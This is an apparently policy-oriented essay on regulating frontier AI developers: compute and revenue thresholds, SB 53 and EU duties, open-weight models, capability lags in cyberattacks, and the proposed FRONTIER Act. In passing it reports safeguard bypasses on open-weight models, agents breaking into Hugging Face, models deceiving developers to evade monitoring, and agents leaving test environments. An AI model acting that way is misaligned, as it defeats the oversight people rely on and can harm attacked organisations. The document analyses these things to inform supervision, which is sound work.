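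A newcomer can make up some of this disadvantage by training on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 by training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming without having to discover for themselves how to solve the problems. A developer can do the same with a competitor's model, although most leading companies forbid this in their terms of use.

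Governments can also fund new developers that private investors would not. Aramco's model used about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in training, just over the European threshold, but a state-owned company with more than $400 billion in yearly revenue could afford a far larger one. A state-funded developer may keep going without customers if its government wants a model under national control.

There should be computing power for some of these companies to use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's laboratory and Meta's laboratory together probably used less than half. But much of the rest was already in use for other work, and the leading laboratories have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole.

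### What removes developers

Keeping up with the leading developers gets more expensive every year, even though any given capability gets cheaper to reach, because the leaders spend their savings on larger training runs. Epoch AI's median forecast assumes that the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year and that the hardware for it will cost $200 billion by 2030. In its cautious scenario, only one or two developers keep spending at the highest level, and three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest.

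Suppose two developers start with equal computing power, and one keeps its training budget fixed while the other increases the computing power of its training runs 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware lets the first developer buy 1.3 times as many operations each year as the year before, so the gap widens by a factor of about 3.5 a year. After 22 months, the developer with the fixed budget has less than a tenth of its rival's computing power and no longer counts as being near the largest run.

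A developer that falls behind the frontier still improves its models. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, compared with 0.55 units for the leading models. At that rate, the developer would take a little under two years to make a year's worth of frontier progress. It might leave a supervisor's list while its models were more dangerous than ever.

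Mergers and hiring can remove a developer much more abruptly. Inflection, a start-up that made two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, stopped competing at the frontier in March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Other deals leave the number of developers unchanged but make one of them richer. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists it with the Google and Meta laboratories among developers that typically get computing power from a parent company. Because California counts affiliates' revenue, a takeover can even add a large frontier developer, if a rich company buys a start-up that has already trained a large enough model.

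Chips are a further obstacle. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which has made it harder for Chinese developers to match the largest American training runs. Developers elsewhere can buy or rent chips, but sometimes only from a competitor. Anthropic, for example, rents some of its computing power from Google. A supplier that runs short will probably serve its own laboratory and its largest customers before a newcomer.

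These obstacles are greatest for companies that want to match the largest training run. They do much less to stop a company from reaching the capability the leaders had a year or two earlier.

### Leading models below the threshold

A fixed threshold can also miss models that a supervisor would want to see. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though computing power remains important for research.

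The disclosure surprised outsiders. In early 2025, the blogger and programmer Willison (2025) had reproduced a statement that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be "much bigger". As recently as 30 November 2026, Sacks associated leading models with about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

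Kaplan thinks public estimates of Claude models' training compute have usually been too high. One possible reason is that Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores when the developer does not publish enough detail. If the developer has found a more efficient training method, the model scores well and its compute is overestimated. In Epoch AI's own checks, such estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its estimate for Claude Opus 4, one of the two models it listed above 10^26 operations, were too high by that factor, the true figure would be about 6.8 × 10^25.

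In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This rules out the explanation that Kaplan had counted only the first stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows exceptions, and guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations.

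One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California's SB 53, and the law sets no expiry date for that status. But a company that had always stayed below the threshold would have no obligations under the law, however capable its models were.

### Which duties survive below 10^26 operations

For a company the law already covers, the answer depends on whether each duty is tied to the company or to a particular model. Most of SB 53's duties concern a developer's "frontier models", which by definition exceed the threshold.

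| Duty in California | Does it apply to a covered company's model below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report at release | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, though the law encourages it |
| Summarise the risks of internal use for the state | No |
| Write and follow a safety framework | Only if the company includes the model in its framework |
| Tell employees about their whistleblower rights | Yes |

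A developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if it discovers that a model it trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations deceived it to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to report the same discovery about a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, although the smaller model might be more capable.

An update can turn a model into a frontier model, because SB 53 adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. A model that started at 9 × 10^25 operations would cross the threshold after an update that used another 2 × 10^25. It is less clear whether a frontier model's computing power counts toward the total for a new, smaller model trained on its outputs, since the new model is not obviously a modification of the old one.

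The safety framework offers a partial remedy, because the law requires a large developer to follow what it wrote. California may therefore be able to enforce a company's promises about its most capable models, whatever their size, but only if the company's framework covers them all rather than just those above 10^26 operations.

New York and Illinois use much the same definitions, so they have the same gap. The European Union's gap is smaller. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be well above its threshold for presuming systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model based on its capabilities.

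California's legislators expected to revisit the threshold. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 acknowledges that smaller systems might pose risks in the future, which might require further legislation. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the Department of Technology until 1 January 2027 to submit its first recommendations on the definitions. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presented this review mainly as a way to avoid covering too many developers as computing power grew. The department will now also have to consider whether the definitions cover too few.

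One of the criteria that the California Department of Technology lists for its recommendations is whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. The threshold of 10^26 operations does badly on this criterion. Specialists misjudged the size of Anthropic's models until Anthropic corrected them, and a developer just below the threshold has no duty to publish how many operations it used.

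### Second-tier developers

In practice, the developers that trail the leaders are regulated mainly by European law. Mistral, Z.ai, ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei and Aramco had each trained at least one model above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, on Epoch AI's estimates. The highest estimate was 3.6 × 10^25, well below 10^26, for a model from Z.ai, then known as Zhipu. If these companies' later models are at least as large, Europe will presume that those models have systemic risk whenever the companies offer them on the European market. California, New York and Illinois would not treat any of these companies as a frontier developer unless it had since started a much larger training run.

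DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Epoch AI put Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24 operations and DeepSeek-V2 at 1.0 × 10^24. Both companies have since released stronger models. For a model of the older size, they would have only the duties that Europe places on all general-purpose models, unless the Commission designated it. Chinese rules from 2023 also require security assessments for many AI services open to the public there, but they focus more on what the services tell users than on catastrophic risk.

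Revenue would make little difference to most of these companies' legal duties in the United States. Nvidia earns far more than $500 million a year, but it has none of the duties of a large frontier developer until it begins training a model above 10^26 operations, when it would take on all of them. Mistral and Z.ai might cross the compute threshold before the revenue threshold, in which case they would start with the lighter duties.

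The second tier of developers is not far behind the frontier. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is how far the frontier advances in a little over four months. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral are also among the least prepared developers, judging by the Future of Life Institute's index. Several of them publish their model weights, which limits what a supervisor can achieve by dealing with the company alone.

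### The count that determines a supervisor's workload

The number of developers matters most for close supervision. Suppose a regulator assigns ten people to each developer, and specialists spend 30 person-weeks examining each major new model. With ten developers and 15 new models a year, the regulator needs 100 assigned staff and about ten specialists. Doubling the number of models would require about ten more specialists, while doubling the number of developers would require 100 more assigned staff, even if the total number of models stayed the same.

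A small office that mainly reads filings should instead watch the number of new frontier models released each year, because it receives a transparency report for each one. The running total of models above a threshold, which forecasts usually lead with, matters little to either regulator because most old models need no new work. The revenue count determines who pays for the office in New York and which companies owe the heavier duties, but it doesn't measure how hard a company is to supervise.

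The number of companies with training runs near the size of the largest will probably stay small until 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. If each company releases two or three of these a year, they would come from five to eight companies. At the top of the forecast range, 35 models would come from 12 to 18 companies. A regulator could still give each company a team, though at the upper end it would be very hard to find enough qualified people.

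Whether the leading companies are the right group to supervise depends on the danger. A model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software may do most harm while it is ahead of the models that defenders use, so a supervisor is right to concentrate on the leaders. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous if the thirtieth company to develop one trains it as if the first did. If methods become six times as efficient each year and spread to everyone, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reproduce the leader's present capabilities in about 15 months. Supervisors of the leading companies would have roughly that long to work out what precautions a new capability needs before companies they do not supervise could build it.

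## What can supervision do about open-weight models?

If a developer gives away a capable AI model, others can use it without waiting 15 months or training their own. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. When a developer keeps the weights private, as Anthropic does, every request passes through computers that it or a partner controls. The developer can refuse a request, ban a user, repair a safeguard overnight or withdraw the model, and a supervisor with enough power can order it to do so. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses this control over the copies that others download.

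Suppose a supervisor learns a month after release that a model gives useful help with a pathogen. The developer of a closed model could switch it off that evening. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its download page, but if 50,000 people had already downloaded the model, their copies would still work.

Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can study how the model works. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

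### Supervision before release

A supervisor has to do most of its work on an open-weight model before the developer publishes the weights. Testing a closed model with its safeguards on shows roughly what the public will get, but the supervisor should remove an open-weight model's safeguards before testing it, because users can remove them too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that removing them from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

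Attackers may not even need to do that. In Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, researchers at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government testers have had similar experiences with other open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) overcame the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro by asking again, as it explains in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

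Two Chinese developers took precautions in 2026. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Moonshot AI said it had cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Leaving out data is more promising because users cannot remove a gap in the model's knowledge, though more training might fill it. A supervisor would want to see how much difference the cut made. Even after the cut, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well at simulated network attacks as a closed model that Anthropic had released in June.

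### Modifiers, hosts and large users

Supervising the original developer is still useful after it releases a model, because it will soon release another. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. Before the company published GLM-5.3, a supervisor could have asked what it had learned about misuse of GLM-5.2.

The people who modify a model are harder to find. Most of their versions are harmless, such as a bank's version trained on its own documents. But the House Homeland Security Committee warns that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. An official who discovers a dangerous version may never learn who made it.

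A repository such as Hugging Face distributes a model's weights and can delete a file, but anyone who already has the file can post it elsewhere. A cloud service that runs the model for customers has much more control, because it can monitor requests and ban users, much as a closed developer does. A supervisor could require the service to do both.

Criminals can avoid that kind of service by renting bare machines or buying their own, but this is inconvenient with the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 320 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of the best consumer graphics cards. The inconvenience is temporary, because models small enough for such cards match the frontier's performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding summarized in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

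Large users are the easiest to reach. In April 2026 the two House committees wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, asking why they had chosen Chinese models and what contact they'd had with the developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The committees published their report on 20 November and added the delivery company DoorDash as a third example.

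Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that American companies, from start-ups to some of the largest, were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. It also reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, and that one assistant built on them handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or held a contract with one, so a regulator checking sales records would have missed both.

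The committees chose three companies as illustrations, so their cases don't establish how common it is for US companies to use Chinese open-weight models, and the committees concede that much of this use is hard to track. They worry mainly about dependence, and expect that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, as it did with Huawei's telephone equipment (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These inquiries would be less useful to a supervisor concerned with catastrophic misuse, because large companies with legal departments are among the users least likely to attack a hospital.

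### Open-weight developers under SB 53 and the AI Act

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a frontier developer that publishes weights must publish the same transparency report as one that sells access. The duty to report critical safety incidents also applies, but it starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will discover few of them.

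Someone who modifies a frontier model is rarely covered, because the compute threshold seems to count only that person's own training. A start-up that downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trained it with another 10^24 would not seem to be covered, even if it used all of that additional training to make the model better at cyberattacks.

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source developers from keeping technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk.

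Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that restricts use by number of users does not qualify as open source. This may soon matter more, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the US House Homeland Security Committee.

Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

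This test identifies companies that have substantially retrained a model but misses people who only remove its safeguards. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, $3,000 buys 1,500 hours, or about 2.2 × 10^21 operations. Someone removing safeguards would have to spend about 1,500 times as much to reach even the fallback threshold. A lower threshold would formally cover more of these people, along with thousands of harmless businesses, but someone planning a crime would not register under either threshold.

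### What officials can demand of Chinese developers

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on a general index of capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest, at 337, and the top American model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, 27 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's. If American officials had blocked Ergo's release, anyone who wanted to misuse a powerful model could still have downloaded the Chinese one.

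China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm and keep out content that the state prohibits. The rules exclude development work that a company does not offer to the public there, so they cover Z.ai's chatbot for Chinese consumers but largely not the weights that Z.ai posts for foreign programmers. Further rules, in force since September 2025, require labels on AI-generated content. None of these rules requires a developer to show, before publishing weights, that the model will not help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid.

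China's government also has reasons to encourage publication. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction might keep some dangerous weights from being published, but Chinese officials would decide which ones for their own purposes.

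The European Union has extensive legal powers over open-weight models from abroad. Offering weights for download in Europe counts as placing the model on the market, so a Chinese provider of a model with systemic risk has the same duties as a European one and must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores these duties, but it would have difficulty collecting the money from a company with no European assets. Fines are a more serious threat to Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, than to a start-up that only posts files.

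If a developer clearly excludes Europe from its licence, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for the European market as the model's provider. The provider's duties then fall on a company the Commission can reach.

American officials have fewer options. The state laws' compute threshold excluded every Chinese developer, based on Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates. The Commerce Department has put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the company but does not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models. Businesses may use Chinese models, though some government departments ban them, as Slashdot noted in relaying a CNBC report.

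Officials can, however, test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and sometimes before its weights come out. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results of a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had no power to delay the weights' release, so if the results had been much worse, the public would have had about four days' notice.

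### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

The usual way to measure the lag is to find the earliest closed model that did as well as a new open-weight one, then count the time between their releases. Epoch AI did this in May 2026 with an index that combines many tests of general ability and found an average lag of four months since January.

Lags in hacking ability matter more to a safety supervisor. In July AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated computer networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The networks have no defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the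 models rank than of what they could do to a well-protected company.

AISI's newest estimate, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), uses three new networks with stronger security. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while open-weight models have become more capable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* instead uses an Epoch AI index of cyber ability.

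| Open-weight model | Type of test | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber index | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Three newer networks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | about 5 months |
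| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General index | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General index | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by about two months in general ability but by about five in attacking networks. GLM-5.2 lagged less on cyber than overall, since CAISI found it similar to a model from February 2026 on cyber but to one from December 2025 overall. A supervisor should therefore not use a model's general lag to predict its lag in a particular dangerous capability.

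The figure also depends on the day it is calculated. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model came out in between. All these lags also describe the past. *How far behind are open models?* reports that DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months. A supervisor would have wanted that number in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, but nobody could calculate it until R1 arrived in January 2025.

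The same analysis describes a bias that can make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score often had some luck on the test. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of an early lucky result.

### Are supervisors watching the wrong models?

In June, the cybersecurity newsletter writer Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that restricting the leading developers' models had become pointless. Anthropic had limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but open-weight models were catching up. The same argument applies to supervision. Even if a regulator puts ten officials inside each of the leading American developers, a criminal can use an open-weight model from a company that none of them has visited. Federal policy has the same gap. According to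 The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but no open ones so far.

The British evidence partly supports this argument. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to easily available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In South Korea, intruders breached several large banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker's software ran on a DeepSeek model.

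But the resellers in the NCSC's statement sell unauthorised access to models. If the model is closed, its developer can look for the accounts and shut them down, and a supervisor can check how hard the developer is trying. The NCSC did not estimate what share of attacks used each source, so the whole rise cannot be attributed to open weights.

Supervising the leaders may also affect how quickly the others catch up. The committees report that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. A supervisor could test whether a leading developer detects this kind of copying. If the tests led to better defences, the others might take longer to catch up, though nobody knows how much longer.

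### Testing the advance warning

AISI, by contrast, thinks the lag gives defenders time to prepare before the abilities of today's best closed models become available without the same safeguards. If so, a supervisor of ten firms also learns something about hundreds of others, because the leaders' models show what downloadable models will later be able to do.

The events of 2026 provide a test.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
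|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, which can build complete cyber exploits by itself, and limits access to it |
| 23 July | British and American testers report that Kimi K3 is far behind the best closed models |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back its weights for two weeks |
| About 28 August | The two weeks end |
| 17 September | CAISI calls GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far |
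| 24 November | The NCSC reports a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September |

Defenders had a useful warning of between four and five months, from Mythos Preview to the end of Z.ai's delay. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations Anthropic let use Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Officials who had watched only open-weight models would have been much worse at predicting what was coming than those who had watched closed models. In the July test, Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced a model that could build complete exploits.

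The lag was a poor guide to the date. In April, AISI's most recent measurements, from 2025, put it at six to ten months. Counted from Mythos Preview, that gave a date between October 2026 and February 2027, but GLM-5.3 arrived at least a month before that range began. The July estimate of four to seven months would have given August to November, which was right but left very little time. AISI cautioned in July that its result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jump.

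GLM-5.3 also may not have fully caught up. Epoch AI's cyber index places it level with closed models from the start of the year, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 could build exploits without matching Mythos Preview at everything, so a supervisor would need to track the specific ability it is worried about.

The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, after two models had solved the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, which had no planted flaw (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)). If open-weight models still lag frontier models by four to seven months, an open-weight model could do the same between April and early July 2027.

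Much of this warning reached the public without supervision, since developers announce their best models and institutes test them. A supervisor inside the company could give the warning months earlier, before the announcement. Suppose 100,000 hospital and utility systems have flaws that such a model could find, and each month their owners fix half of the systems that are still vulnerable. After four months, 6,250 would remain vulnerable. If a supervisor had seen the model's ability two months earlier and persuaded the owners to start then, about 1,560 would remain vulnerable by the same date.

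### When the warning fails

The calculation assumes that owners act on warnings. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks was new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks, so the victims had in effect had years of warning. A supervisor would therefore have to work with the regulators of hospitals, banks and utilities, which can order repairs. It might have to do this without revealing a developer's secrets.

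Fixing flaws also creates a danger. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, after the browser's makers had published the corrected code but before they had shipped it to users. A defender who uses the months of warning to repair a flaw in open-source software may therefore show attackers where it is, unless the update reaches users almost at once.

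Supervisors may get no warning if thieves steal a leading company's weights, or if the company publishes them itself. An open-weight developer could also reach a dangerous ability first, perhaps by concentrating on a subject that the leading companies avoid. Supervisors have to test the leading companies' models with safeguards off, as AISI and CAISI did in July, because otherwise a model that refuses to help will look like one that can't.

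Biology is the hardest case. Software companies can repair a browser in days, but a new vaccine usually takes years, and even an emergency programme needs most of a year before it can protect many people. If a closed model could help a novice make a pathogen and an open-weight model could do the same five months later, the supervisor would have too little warning for most defences. The supervisor would have to use those months to persuade open-weight developers, most of whom are in China, to leave the relevant data out of training or keep their weights private.

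## How could close supervision survive more developers?

A regulator whose staff stays the same while the number of developers quadruples has to watch some of them less closely. Suppose it employs 150 people and covers forty developers that have trained models above the compute threshold, and five of those developers are much larger than the rest. If 40 of the staff write rules, bring cases and handle incident reports, 110 remain to supervise individual developers. An equal split would give each developer 2.75 people, too few for close supervision. The regulator could instead sort developers into tiers, cover only companies that spend heavily on AI, or have private organisations do much of the examining.

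### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers into tiers by size. Each tier would have all the duties of the tier below it, plus more. Representative Jay Obernolte and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July. They drew it from the broader Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

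| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report at each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk |
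| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The top tier would probably start with about five companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin referred to "the handful of companies" at the leading edge.

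An auditor checks whether a large developer followed its own safety framework. In the assessment, a verifier (formally an independent verification organisation) judges whether a very large developer's framework and practices are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to each verifier's judgment. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework, which California's law does not do.

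Suppose a verifier finds that a very large developer cannot tell when its agents leave a test environment. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot keep a submitted finding from officials. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the plan is enough. Officials can also ask for the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, or order an extra assessment. For developers in the lower tiers, officials would mostly have to rely on what the developers file.

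The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model, including its internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But only verifiers must refer such a risk to the Secretary, within 72 hours, and only very large developers, about five companies, must have a verifier. The Secretary is therefore less sure to be warned about a risk at a smaller frontier developer.

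A developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier, which leaves a gap. A laboratory that spent $12 billion of investors' money in three years but sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier. It would have to report incidents, but it would not have to write a safety framework, undergo an audit or provide summaries of internal use. If it never released a model, it would not have to publish a transparency report either.

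The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Raising the financial thresholds could keep the top tier small as spending grows across the industry. But the Under Secretary needs to be able to lower the compute threshold, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider these efficiency gains, but if dangerous models were found below the threshold, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to lower it.

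Another weakness is that the bill funds only part of the office's work. Large developers would pay a fee that covers the cost of the register, but the bill provides no money for the rest, such as reviewing incidents and licensing verifiers. At $250,000 a person, an office of 150 would cost $37.5 million a year. Five very large developers could cover all of that by paying $7.5 million each. Even for a company that had just qualified as very large, this would be less than half a percent of average yearly revenue.

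Congress has made little visible progress on the bill. By early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action except its referral to two House committees the day it was introduced. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, had been pressing for a September committee session to amend the bill and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the start of October, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described efforts to pass binding safeguards as stalled.

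### How the European Central Bank divides its banks

The European Central Bank has divided banks into two tiers since November 2014. It directly supervises the banks it classes as significant, which at the start held more than 80 percent of the euro area's banking assets. National authorities supervised the other 3,500 or so. A bank normally becomes significant when its assets exceed €30 billion, but the central bank also directly supervises the three most significant banks in each country, whatever their size.

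A less significant bank still has a supervisor that can inspect it, and the central bank can take over its supervision at any time. In 2019 the central bank did so with PNB Banka, a small Latvian bank, at the request of Latvia's regulator, and within months it declared the bank to be failing.

The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of that takeover. If a developer with $300 million in revenue trained the most dangerous model on the market, officials could not move the developer into the top tier. They could act only if the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

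The states might have supervised the smaller developers, as national authorities supervise Europe's smaller banks. But the bill would displace state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, but nobody would supervise the smaller developers day to day.

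Size is also a better guide to danger in banking than in AI. A bank with €500 billion in assets will nearly always do more damage when it fails than one with €5 billion. An AI developer's spending is some indication of how new its models' abilities are, but a small company's model can give a poisoner the same instructions as a large company's.

### Spending tests

In their 2025 paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using spending, instead of a compute threshold, to decide which developers a law covers. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

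They argue that companies change more slowly than models do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better when it has more time. It uses that extra computing power after training, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't count it. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, though it was almost certainly trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Legislators can track which companies spend billions on AI more easily than they can track which technical measure currently predicts a model's abilities.

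A company-wide law can also cover dangers that no single model creates. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. Or it might own a capable agent that is poor at biology and a less capable model that is very good at it, and the two together might be more dangerous than either alone. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found, so nobody would have to decide whether an update had produced a "new" model.

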